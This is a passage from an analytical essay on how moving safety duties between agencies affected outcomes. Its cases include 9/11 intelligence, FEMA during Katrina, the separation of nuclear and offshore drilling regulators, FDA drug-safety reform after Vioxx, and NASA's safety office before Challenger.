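The unit also failed at its own job. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda operative, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. It then lost him and a companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, in Bangkok. The two men flew to Los Angeles and later took part in the September 2001 hijackings. In March 2000 the bin Laden unit received a cable reporting that Hazmi had gone to Los Angeles. Several people opened it, according to the 9/11 Commission, but nobody acted.

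This happened partly because of how the CIA divided its work. An FBI agent follows a case from beginning to end, but the unit's desk officers did not have cases to follow in this way. When the CIA lost track of the two men in Bangkok, the desk officer moved on to other work and was no longer responsible for them when the cable arrived. One CIA official compared the CIA's approach to a zone defence in sport, in which players guard areas, and the FBI's to man-to-man marking. The unit's director told the 9/11 Commission that he hadn't thought it was his job to direct what should be done.

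An FBI analyst on loan to the unit, whom the commission calls "Mary", eventually found the cable. In the summer of 2001, a CIA colleague had asked her to reread the Kuala Lumpur file in her free time. She started on 24 July, found the cable on 21 August and saw at once what it meant. The next day, immigration officials confirmed that Mihdhar had re-entered the United States in July.

The search then stalled inside the FBI. A headquarters analyst marked the request to the New York office "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. It assigned one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. More experienced criminal investigators wanted to help, but headquarters kept them out because it misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission thought that detaining the two men could have disrupted the plot, although finding them in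 time would have taken luck as well as skill. Placing an FBI analyst in the unit did help, but only after eighteen months, and only because someone asked her to do work that nobody was responsible for.

Long-term analysis also suffered. The Center had 30 to 40 analysts, and the CIA's deputy director conceded that they worked mostly on intelligence collection issues. The Center set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September. Nobody at the Center had studied how terrorists might use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon, or listed warning signs such as suspects learning to fly large jets.

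Other parts of the intelligence system knew how to do such studies. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, analysts had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks, mostly by the Soviet Union. Responsibility for warnings about terrorism had passed from the national intelligence officer for warning to the Center, which hardly ever used these methods. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they "were not really tried". So a dedicated unit can take over a task without acquiring the skills it requires. The conflict that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe also reappeared inside the Center, where daily operations crowded out work whose value was hard to see.

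A later internal review, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), was harsher. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it found that neither the Center nor any other part of the CIA had produced a comprehensive strategic assessment of al-Qaeda. CBS News reported that it also found the bin Laden unit overworked and lacking in experience, expertise and training. Tenet disputed the finding that he had no strategic plan, calling it "flat wrong" in a statement quoted in HeraldNet's *9/11 inquiry finds fault with CIA*. A former CIA officer, writing in the Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, offered a simpler explanation, that the CIA had no spies inside al-Qaeda. If he is right, reorganising the agency would have helped only if it had produced better spies.

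Existing units across the government did take terrorism seriously during one period. In December 1999, Jordan arrested 16 people who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border. Television news covered both stories. For a few weeks, information flowed widely, even from the FBI, and reached airport managers and local police who had never seen such material before. When the alert ended, counterterrorism again became a secret matter for a few specialists. Existing units can evidently take on a new risk when everyone can see it, but the specialists' secrecy usually keeps others from seeing it.

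### The FBI's other priorities

Inside the United States, the FBI was responsible for terrorism, along with bank robbery, fraud and drugs. Its 56 field offices largely set their own priorities, and most agents who became managers had little counterterrorism experience. The bureau measured performance by arrests, indictments, prosecutions and convictions, so a long intelligence investigation that might never produce any of these did little for an agent's career. This is close to a textbook case of measurable work displacing work that can't be measured.

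Headquarters tried to change this while leaving the duty with the field offices. In 1998 it made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, its top priority for the first time, and in 1999 it created a separate Counterterrorism Division. But the 9/11 Commission found that counterterrorism spending stayed fairly constant from 1998 to 2001, and that in 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism. New agents spent three days of a 16-week course on counterterrorism and counterintelligence. When the new division's head presented a plan to bring the bureau to its maximum feasible capacity by 2005, field executives told him they didn't have the analysts or linguists to carry it out.

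FBI officials blamed Congress and the White House budget office for this. Louis Freeh, the director until June 2001, testified that the programme had been very effective for the money it had. But according to Salon (2004), the commission's staff quoted former attorney general Janet Reno as saying Freeh had refused to shift available funds to counterterrorism. Both accounts could be partly true. The FBI's counterterrorism budget had tripled in the mid-1990s, so Congress hadn't ignored the subject, but field offices often spent the money on other things.

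The new division also had trouble finding out what others in the FBI knew. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He addressed it to the managers of the FBI's bin Laden unit, among others, but those managers did not see it until after the attacks. When the FBI arrested a suspicious flight student in Minnesota, Tenet, the CIA director, learned of it weeks before the FBI's head of counterterrorism did.

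### A new agency or a changed FBI?

After the attacks many people wanted to take domestic intelligence away from the FBI and give it to a new agency, often citing Britain's Security Service, MI5. The 9/11 Commission accepted that the bureau had long favoured criminal justice over national security, but it rejected a new agency for several reasons:

- The FBI already had 28,000 employees, 56 field offices, 400 satellite offices, and a network of informants, all of which a new agency would have to build or acquire.
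- Terrorism cases quickly become criminal cases, and often start from ordinary crimes such as money laundering or smuggling, so it helps to have both kinds of investigator in one place.
- Creating an agency would distract the officials most responsible for counterterrorism while the threat was still high, and would add another body that had to share information.
- The FBI was used to collecting sensitive intelligence within the law, and legal oversight might be harder outside the Justice Department.

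The commission instead wanted a specialised national security workforce inside the FBI. New agents would start with assignments in both crime and intelligence, and could then specialise for the rest of their careers. All senior managers, including those on the criminal side, would have to qualify as intelligence officers. Each field office would have a deputy-level official for national security, and the budget would show the bureau's national security spending separately.

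These measures would keep the information-sharing benefits of a single agency while changing what its staff got promoted for. The commission was not sure the measures would last. It assumed in its recommendation that the FBI would make "an all-out effort to institutionalize change", but it feared that field offices would go back to focusing on ordinary crime. Two years after the attacks, it had found gaps between the announced reforms and practice in the field.

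Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought the remedy wouldn't work. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) and later books, he argued that detectives and intelligence officers need different habits. Detectives start with a crime and collect evidence that will convince a jury, so an arrest is a success, while intelligence officers start with fragments about something that hasn't happened and may want a suspect left alone for months to find his associates. Posner expected the detectives to keep dominating any organisation that contained both, much as Wilson's account of agency missions would predict. He proposed a small agency with no power of arrest, and pointed out that several other democracies already had one.

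Canada's experience complicates his argument. In 1984 it moved security intelligence from its national police to a new civilian service. A year later a bomb destroyed Air India Flight 182, which had left from Canada, and killed 329 people. A public inquiry led by retired judge John Major reported in 2010 that the new service and the police had failed to share information properly, and that the service had erased wiretap recordings the police might have used as evidence. The service was still new, so these failures may reflect the difficulty of the transition more than the effects of separation in general.

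A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction proposed a middle course in March 2005. Its chapter on domestic intelligence, *Intelligence at Home*, concluded that the FBI had not built its intelligence programme in a way that promoted joint work with other agencies. The Washington Times (2005) reported that only 38 of the bureau's 1,720 intelligence analysts worked in its intelligence directorate. The commission proposed a National Security Service inside the FBI that would unite counterterrorism, counterintelligence and intelligence analysis and answer to the new Director of National Intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), this would have been the first time the FBI gave an outsider control over any of its operatives.

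President George W. Bush accepted the main idea, and the FBI set up a National Security Branch in September 2005. The branch brought the relevant divisions under one executive, but the field offices still handled both criminal and national security work. The arrangement was therefore closer to hub and spoke than to a separate agency.

Congress later paid for a study of the remaining option. *Reorganizing U.S. Domestic Intelligence* (2008), by Gregory Treverton of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared ways of arranging domestic intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security had asked RAND not to make a recommendation. Treverton identified five problems with the existing arrangements and found that a new agency would address only some of them. He also suggested asking how much a new agency would have to reduce terrorism to be worth its cost. To use invented figures, if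 the agency costs an extra $500 million a year and terrorism causes expected losses of $5 billion a year, the agency has to cut those losses by 10% to break even. If the expected losses are $1 billion, it has to halve them. This calculation doesn't show whether an agency would achieve either reduction, but to use it, the agency's supporters have to state how large a reduction they expect.

Ten years after the reorganisation, a second panel, the 9/11 Review Commission, reviewed the results. *The FBI* (Hoffman, Meese and Roemer, 2015) credited the bureau with real progress since 2001 but found that its intelligence analysis and use of human sources still lagged behind its law enforcement work. This is roughly the pattern Posner predicted, though the intelligence work did improve, if more slowly. The panel was not fully independent, since its staff reported administratively to the FBI. That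 might have made the report gentler, so its criticism of the bureau's analysis is more credible. The absence of another attack on the scale of September 2001 can't show whether the reorganisation worked, because the government changed a great deal else at the same time.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had the opposite problem. Its established duty was disaster relief, and Congress moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security, which was devoted to a different risk, terrorism. The department opened in 2003 with 22 existing agencies, and FEMA joined in March. The move was reasonable, since bombings and floods both require shelters, rescue teams and emergency money, and one department could plan for both. But FEMA's director had previously reported to the president, and for part of the 1990s had also sat in the cabinet. Now he reported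 to a secretary whose main job was preventing terrorism.

FEMA also lost control of grants that help states and cities prepare for emergencies. These mattered because FEMA does much of its work through state and local officials, and the grants gave both sides a reason to plan together before a disaster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for first responders that year went to programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism.

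Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the next month. The levees around New Orleans failed, tens of thousands of people waited for days in the city without enough food or water, and well over a thousand died. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, resigned two weeks after the storm. He later told senators that the department had neglected natural disasters, and that officials would have rushed to respond if someone had reported that terrorists had blown up a levee. Brown had an interest in blaming the department, but the grant figures support his claim of neglect.

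A Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), partly supported him. It found that moving preparedness grants elsewhere in the department had damaged FEMA's relationships with state and local officials. But it concluded that FEMA had never been ready for a catastrophe of Katrina's size, even before the merger. FEMA was still independent when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, and it responded so slowly that some members of Congress wanted to abolish it.

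Other causes had little to do with FEMA's place within the Department of Homeland Security. Brown had little experience of emergency management before he joined the agency. Levees designed by the Army Corps of Engineers gave way. The mayor of New Orleans did not order a mandatory evacuation until about 19 hours before landfall, according to a House committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). An independent FEMA seems unlikely to have prevented any of these problems, except perhaps the first.

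The Coast Guard joined the department on the same day as FEMA, yet it rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. The law that created the department required it to keep the Coast Guard intact and protected its older duties, including search and rescue. The Coast Guard also had its own helicopters, boats and crews, so it could act without persuading anyone else. FEMA had neither advantage. An agency can therefore keep doing its old duties after joining a department with a new main purpose, but one that depends mainly on other people's goodwill seems much easier to weaken. Rescuing people from roofs is also simpler than coordinating a whole relief effort, so the comparison probably makes the Coast Guard look better than it should.

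The Senate committee wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger agency inside the department, but Congress chose to reform it instead. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 returned most preparedness work to FEMA, restricted the secretary's power to reorganise it, and allowed its head to advise the president directly during emergencies. The act also required FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management, which addressed one of the failures that a new structure alone would not have fixed.

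FEMA's later record under the same structure was mixed. Many officials praised its response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, FEMA admitted in its own review that it had been short of supplies and trained staff. Displacing FEMA's old duty probably made the response to Katrina worse, but the size of a disaster and the quality of an agency's people and preparations can matter at least as much as the agency's place in the government.

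### The White House pandemic office

The National Security Council staff advise the president and coordinate departments. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016, President Barack Obama's administration added a small directorate for global health security and biodefence to the staff. Its senior director's main job was to notice outbreaks early and get the health, defence and foreign aid agencies to act together.

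In May 2018 John Bolton, President Donald Trump's national security adviser, merged the directorate into a wider one that also covered weapons of mass destruction and arms control. Its senior director, Timothy Ziemer, left and had no direct successor. The decision drew some criticism at the time and much more when COVID-19 arrived.

Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, criticized the merger in *The Washington Post* in March 2020. She compared the office to a smoke alarm and argued that closing it had contributed to the government's slow response at home. She acknowledged that biological experts still worked at the White House, but said no senior official there had pandemics as a full-time responsibility. In a fast outbreak, such an official would ask every day whether the country had enough tests and masks.

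Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper three days later that nobody had dissolved the office. He said that the National Security Council staff had grown too large, and that combining three overlapping teams had reduced duplication while keeping the expertise. He thought the merged team was stronger because experts on biological weapons could work with experts on natural outbreaks.

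Cameron and Morrison agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether it matters that one senior person works only on pandemics. The theory in the last section supports Cameron's view, at least for quiet years, because arms control brings regular negotiations and deadlines while pandemic preparation can always be postponed. Morrison's point about shared knowledge is also fair, since the two kinds of biological threat require many of the same laboratories and vaccines.

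The events of early 2020 don't settle whether merging the directorate weakened the response. Some of the earliest alarm in the White House came from National Security Council staff, including the deputy national security adviser, Matthew Pottinger, so the council could still spot the threat after the merger. One of the worst early failures was a faulty test kit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would have been responsible for making the kits under either structure. The directorate's staff might have noticed the problem sooner and pressed harder for an alternative, but they could not have ordered one. They had also left behind a 69-page playbook for outbreaks, which the administration did not follow. Cameron's alarm might have come earlier, but the White House might still have ignored it.

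President Joe Biden restored the directorate in January 2021, and Cameron returned to lead it. In December 2022, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law, within the Executive Office of the President, so that a future national security adviser could not merge it into another unit. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician.

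The law did not protect the office for long. After Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the White House left it almost without staff. Gerald Parker, the National Security Council official who handled biosecurity and whom many expected to lead the office, resigned that July. The office still existed in law, but Congress couldn't make the president staff it or take its advice.

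## Did separating regulators from conflicting duties make them safer?

Regulators often face a harder version of the problem Biber saw in the Forest Service, because they must also promote the industry they restrain, a duty that competes with safety. After a disaster, politicians tend to give the two duties to separate agencies. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974 and for offshore drilling in 2010. Congress considered a similar split after a drug scandal in 2004 but decided against it, which allows a rough comparison.

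### Nuclear power

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the weapons programme. In 1954 it told the AEC to encourage private nuclear power as well, and to write rules to protect the public from it. An official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". That seems right, because the duties conflicted but most of the people who understood reactors well enough to regulate them worked for the AEC.

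In 1961 the AEC put its regulatory staff under their own director, but the same commissioners still oversaw both regulation and the agency's other work, and the agency kept losing credibility on safety. In October 1974 the U.S. Congress passed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which abolished the AEC. The act moved research and weapons work to a new energy agency, later part of the Department of Energy, and regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the act also requires officers of nuclear firms to report any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, with a civil penalty for knowingly failing to do so. The NRC therefore had a single purpose and better access to information, but most of its staff came from the AEC.

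On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and the core was badly damaged, though little radiation escaped. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the causes of the accident.

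The Kemeny Commission wrote in the *Overview* of its report that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The commission saw this influence in key officials below the top level and in the agency's reluctance to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed. It also criticised the label "generic", which NRC staff used for problems that affected several plants. A plant could get its licence without solving a generic problem, and the NRC had no strict procedure for making sure anyone else solved it.

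This is fairly good evidence that a new agency can inherit its predecessor's habits along with its staff. But the commission could examine only four years of the NRC's work and did not compare it with the AEC's, so we can't tell whether the split had improved regulation, even if not by enough.

Many of the NRC's failures also had little to do with promoting nuclear power. Its staff concentrated on licensing plants and paid less attention to them once they were running. They collected a lot of information about incidents but had no systematic way to look for patterns in it. The same kind of valve had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at that company had warned that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, as some had already done at another plant. People inside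 the NRC had given similar warnings, but none of these warnings led to new instructions for operators. The valve was not listed as "safety-related" equipment, so it did not get the strictest reviews.

Splitting the AEC removed one duty that competed with safety, but licensing then seems to have crowded out monitoring for patterns inside the new agency, since licensing has an applicant waiting for a decision and monitoring does not. The Presidential Commission's *Attitudes and Practices*, another part of the Kemeny report, describes a problem that no split could have solved. After years without harm to any member of the public, regulators and companies had become convinced that the plants were safe enough, and they treated compliance with the rules as if it were safety.

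The commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, who could bring in new people. Carter kept the five but strengthened the chairman's powers. The NRC also set up an office to take on the neglected task of analysing reports from operating plants.

Congress has never recombined the NRC with the agencies that promote nuclear power, but politicians have changed its priorities in other ways. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. These may be sensible corrections to the NRC's excessive caution, but they show that a regulator can regain a promotional aim without being reorganised.

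### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service, which the Department of the Interior created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. According to The Regulatory Review, Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, said that the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Within a month he ordered it to be split up. Royalty collection moved to a separate revenue office in 2010. A year later, leasing moved to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and inspections to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

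During that year, leasing and inspection stayed together in a temporary bureau. In October 2010 that bureau issued two of the main safety rules that followed the disaster, one on well design and one requiring companies to run safety management systems. Leasing had not yet been separated from safety, so the separation cannot explain those rules.

Carrigan's *Structured to Fail* (2012), a dissertation that he turned into a book in 2017, is the most thorough challenge to Salazar's diagnosis. He compared federal agencies statistically, using the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes under President George W. Bush, and wrote a detailed case study of the Minerals Management Service. Regulators with other duties scored worse on average, so he doesn't claim that combining duties is harmless. But the ratings mostly reflect whether programmes were well run and met their goals, which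 is different from preventing blowouts, and an average can't explain why one particular agency failed. That explanation has to come from the case study, from which Carrigan concluded that conflicting duties were not the main cause of the agency's failure.

He argues that the service had already separated royalties from safety in practice. The revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado and the offshore staff mostly around the Gulf. The two groups belonged to different divisions, whose heads both reported to the director. It's hard to see how royalty auditors near Denver could have influenced a rig inspection in Louisiana.

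The other argument is that the service favoured drilling because elected politicians and much of the public wanted it to. In 2008, with petrol above $4 a gallon, President Bush lifted a ban on drilling in many offshore areas, and Congress let its own ban lapse. Three weeks before the blowout, President Obama proposed opening more areas. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post from Middlebury College, similarly argues that members of Congress from the Gulf region expected the service to issue permits quickly.

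Staffing figures from a 2010 Interior review give some support to the political explanation. The service had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, but 10 inspectors for 23 facilities in the Pacific. The Pacific therefore had more than twenty times as many inspectors per facility, even though both regions had the same structure and the same supposedly conflicting duties. Californians had disliked offshore drilling since a large spill near Santa Barbara in 1969, while many jobs in Louisiana depended on it. The regions differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

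Carrigan's point about distance is much stronger for royalties than for leasing. The people who leased the seabed and the people who inspected the rigs worked in the same division, often in the same regional office. A federal commission concluded in 2011 that giving leasing and safety to one office had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals", as quoted in the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). The political explanation doesn't rule out a structural one, because a director pushed to lease more seabed can more easily pressure the inspectors if he also manages them. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, accept that organisational choices can affect how regulators perform, so the disagreement is about how much of this failure those choices explain.

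### The new safety bureau

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the bureau responsible only for safety was slow to improve, which suggests that conflicting duties had not been the main problem. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), the bureau still relied on policies and procedures from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. More than four years after it opened, it had not finished a policy on who was responsible for investigations or updated its procedures for carrying them out. GAO made nine recommendations, with which Interior neither agreed nor disagreed, and in February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government programmes.

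One problem was who supervised environmental compliance staff in the regions. After the split, they had reported to a division chief at headquarters. In February 2015 the bureau put them back under regional managers, according to Petroleum News, and GAO told it to analyse the risks of doing so. The old service had managed its inspectors through regional offices close to the industry, an arrangement that reformers had blamed. The change partly restored that arrangement, although the bureau no longer handled leasing.

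The bureau also struggled to use its own staff's knowledge. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) describes trouble with several important initiatives, including one to choose facilities for inspection based on risk. Frank Rusco, who led GAO's review, told a House subcommittee that headquarters mistrusted regional staff and relied heavily on outside consultants instead, as the Oil & Gas Journal reported in *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict trouble from this, since the regional staff had the information and headquarters had the formal authority.

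Oversight later improved. In a 2021 review, nearly ten years after the bureau opened, GAO found that the bureau had met all its criteria for restructuring offshore oversight, after a programme of more than 180 actions, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. But the bureau still fell short on some duties. In February 2024, the Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2024) reported that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for plugging or removal, over 75% of the infrastructure that companies should have been dismantling. GAO found that the bureau did not effectively enforce the deadlines.

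The bureau's rules on controlling wells also changed with the president. It tightened them in 2016, relaxed some in 2019 and tightened them again in 2023, while its structure and official purpose stayed the same. Carrigan's emphasis on politics looks right here. None of this shows whether another Deepwater Horizon became less likely, because blowouts of that size are too rare to reveal a change in their frequency.

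### Recombining leasing and safety

On 10 July 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, signed an order merging the offshore leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office stays independent. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives two main reasons for the merger. The two bureaus duplicated executives, computer systems and support staff, although many of their offices were already in the same places. Reviews of the disaster had also traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, rather than to the organisation of the old service.

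The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a distracted regulator could have missed chances to stop the blowout even if BP and its contractors caused it. The 2011 commission criticised both the companies and the regulator. The merger also keeps royalty collection separate, though Carrigan's evidence suggests it had little to do with safety, and reunites leasing and inspection, where a conflict is more plausible.

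The case for merging is still reasonable. Erik Milito, who heads an offshore industry association, argued in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two overlapping agencies administer the same law can cause inconsistency and delay. Interior also points out that stricter rules on well control, blowout preventers and safety management remain in force, and it promised "no regulatory rollbacks" in its *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. But the rules need enough people to enforce them. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, though Burgum says he wants more inspectors. The lead investigator of the 2011 commission called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought the new agency could still focus on safety if Interior designed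 it properly.

That design is unfinished. The new agency's director has nine months to settle the structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. Meanwhile, the old bureaus keep the powers they need to operate. An early acting director, Matthew Giacona, was simultaneously acting head of the leasing bureau, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*. His successor, Mike Olsen, announced an auction of seabed mining leases near American Samoa for 19 November, The Maritime Executive reported in *Trump Administration Sets Date for First Seabed Mining Lease Auction*. One auction is limited evidence, and a better test will be whether the head of safety can delay a lease or permit that the director wants.

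### Vioxx and the office that approved it

In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a popular painkiller, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Two months later David Graham, a safety scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee that the agency, as it was then organised, could not protect Americans from another Vioxx. He and his colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

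Graham objected to the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approving medicines and deciding whether to restrict them when problems appeared. A smaller Office of Drug Safety studied reports of harm, but it could only advise. Officials who had approved a drug might not want to admit a mistake. They also had deadlines, because drug companies had paid fees for faster reviews since 1992. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend those fees on the safety of drugs already on sale. GAO reported in 2006 that the safety office had no independent authority and that it and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years.

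Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Dodd proposed a new centre for drugs already on the market. It would sit inside the FDA but answer directly to the commissioner, with its own power to act. In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, instead recommended putting a member of the safety office on the review team for every new drug. After approval, the safety office and the office that reviews new drugs would share authority over any action on safety.

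The argument for keeping the offices together is that a drug's risks can only be judged against its benefits. A 1% chance of a heart attack is far too high for a headache pill but might be acceptable for a cancer drug. The reviewers who spent months on the original trials know the benefits best, and a centre responsible only for harms could withdraw useful drugs too readily.

How well shared authority works depends on what happens when the offices disagree. As an invented example, suppose that a drug is dangerous, that the approving office would recognise this 40% of the time and the safety office 70% of the time, and that their judgements are independent. If the FDA acts only when both recognise the danger, it acts 28% of the time, less often than if either office decided alone. The offices disagree 54% of the time. If a superior settles those disputes and sides with the worried office half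 the time, the FDA acts 55% of the time. That is more often than the approving office would act alone but less often than the safety office would, although the safety office alone would presumably also restrict more safe drugs. Shared authority therefore needs a quick way to settle disputes, because without one each office has a veto.

### What Congress did instead

A trial in 2000 pointed to a risk of heart attacks from Vioxx, but the warning did not reach the label until April 2002, partly because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The FDA could threaten to take a drug off the market but could not order a new warning, and a separate safety centre would have had to negotiate too.

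The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA power to order new safety studies and label changes after a drug was approved, and to require special precautions, such as limiting which doctors can prescribe it. The act also increased the fees available for safety work and required the agency to build a system by 2012 for finding harms in the health records of 100 million people. Congress did not create a separate centre, and the Senate rejected by one vote Grassley's amendment to give the safety office joint authority. But the act required the FDA to consult both offices before imposing special precautions, and an internal agreement in 2009 gave the safety office an equal voice.

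A dispute over the diabetes drug Avandia soon tested this. In 2010 the head of the safety office wanted to withdraw the drug because of evidence that it caused heart attacks, while senior officials in the approving office wanted to keep it on sale. Their superior, Janet Woodcock, kept it on the market but severely restricted its use. The FDA lifted most of those restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks. A separate centre with its own powers would probably have withdrawn the drug, perhaps wrongly. The approving office alone would probably have done less in 2010, which might have been the worse decision given the evidence at the time.

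Later evaluations examined the FDA's tools more than its sharing of authority. GAO reported in 2009 that the FDA intended to give the safety office more responsibility but had no comprehensive plan to prepare it for the work. In 2013 the health department's inspector general reviewed 49 of the special precaution programmes and reported that the FDA had judged only seven to have met all their goals. In a report released in 2016, GAO found that the FDA's data on safety problems and required studies were too unreliable for proper oversight. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving the safety office an equal voice makes the FDA act sooner on dangerous drugs.

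### What each reform changed

| | Nuclear split, 1974 | Offshore split, 2010–11 | Drug safety reform, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly the AEC's regulators | Mostly the old service's inspectors, with more hired later | The same two offices, with more money for safety |
| Incentives | No duty to promote, but licensing crowded out monitoring | No duty to lease, but political pressure continued | Approval deadlines stayed, and the safety office gained a voice |
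| Information | Firms had to report defects, but few people analysed the reports | Old investigation procedures still in use in 2016 | A new system for searching health records |
| Legal powers | Mostly inherited, with a penalty for hiding defects | Little from the split itself, since new rules came separately | Power to order studies, warnings and precautions |

The drug reform moved the fewest people but made the biggest changes to what regulators could learn and order. Congress could have combined those powers with a separate centre, so this doesn't show that separation is useless. A split by itself removes the manager who trades safety against another duty, so it should help most where a manager was making that trade. That seems likely for offshore leasing and unlikely for royalties. The new agency still has to replace old procedures, win the trust of its field staff and find time for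 work that no applicant is waiting for. The offshore bureau needed nearly a decade for much of this.

The legal basis of a split also affects how long it lasts. Congress separated nuclear regulation by law, and it remains separate more than fifty years later. Salazar divided the offshore service with a secretary's order, and sixteen years later Burgum reunited most of it with another.

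## What happened to in-house safety offices at NASA, Microsoft and Facebook?

A safety office inside an organisation answers to the same leaders as the people whose work it checks, whereas a regulator works for someone other than the companies it inspects. The organisation's leaders can usually shrink, move or close the office without asking anyone. NASA's safety staff stayed quiet before two fatal accidents, seventeen years apart. Microsoft broke up its central security group after twelve years and later built something similar in a different form. Facebook dispersed its elections team a month after the 2020 presidential election.

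### The silent safety programme

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas leaked through. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident investigated. It is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman.

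When the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA had a safety, reliability and quality assurance programme, with staff at headquarters and at each of the centres that worked on the shuttle. In a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", the commission that investigated the accident reported that it had heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned these staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to a conference call the night before the launch, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly and managers overruled them. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

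The safety staff's place in the organisation partly explains the silence. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety groups reported to the supervisors who were getting the shuttle ready to fly. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as flights increased, apparently because managers thought an "operational" shuttle needed less checking than an experimental one.

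But the safety staff also made mistakes that a better reporting line might not have prevented. Inspectors had found damage in the main booster joints on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. Marshall's head of quality told the commission that the data "just jumps off the page at you" once assembled properly, but nobody had assembled it. Most of the problem reports described the joint as having a reliable backup seal, although NASA had formally stopped counting on one in 1982. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle programme as a whole, proposed that other centres stop reporting most flight safety problems to the programme's managers, in order to streamline the system.

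Senior managers therefore made decisions with poor information. In July 1985 Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at headquarters, heard that testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure would reduce the damage to the rings. Nobody told him that NASA was already using the higher pressure, that all four nozzle joints tested that way had come back damaged, or that the test could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings.

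The Rogers Commission thought that an effective safety programme might have prevented the accident. That is plausible, although Thiokol's own engineers had already seen the danger. They had no way to get their argument past their managers, but a safety officer on the conference call could have taken it to Moore.

### An office without its own money

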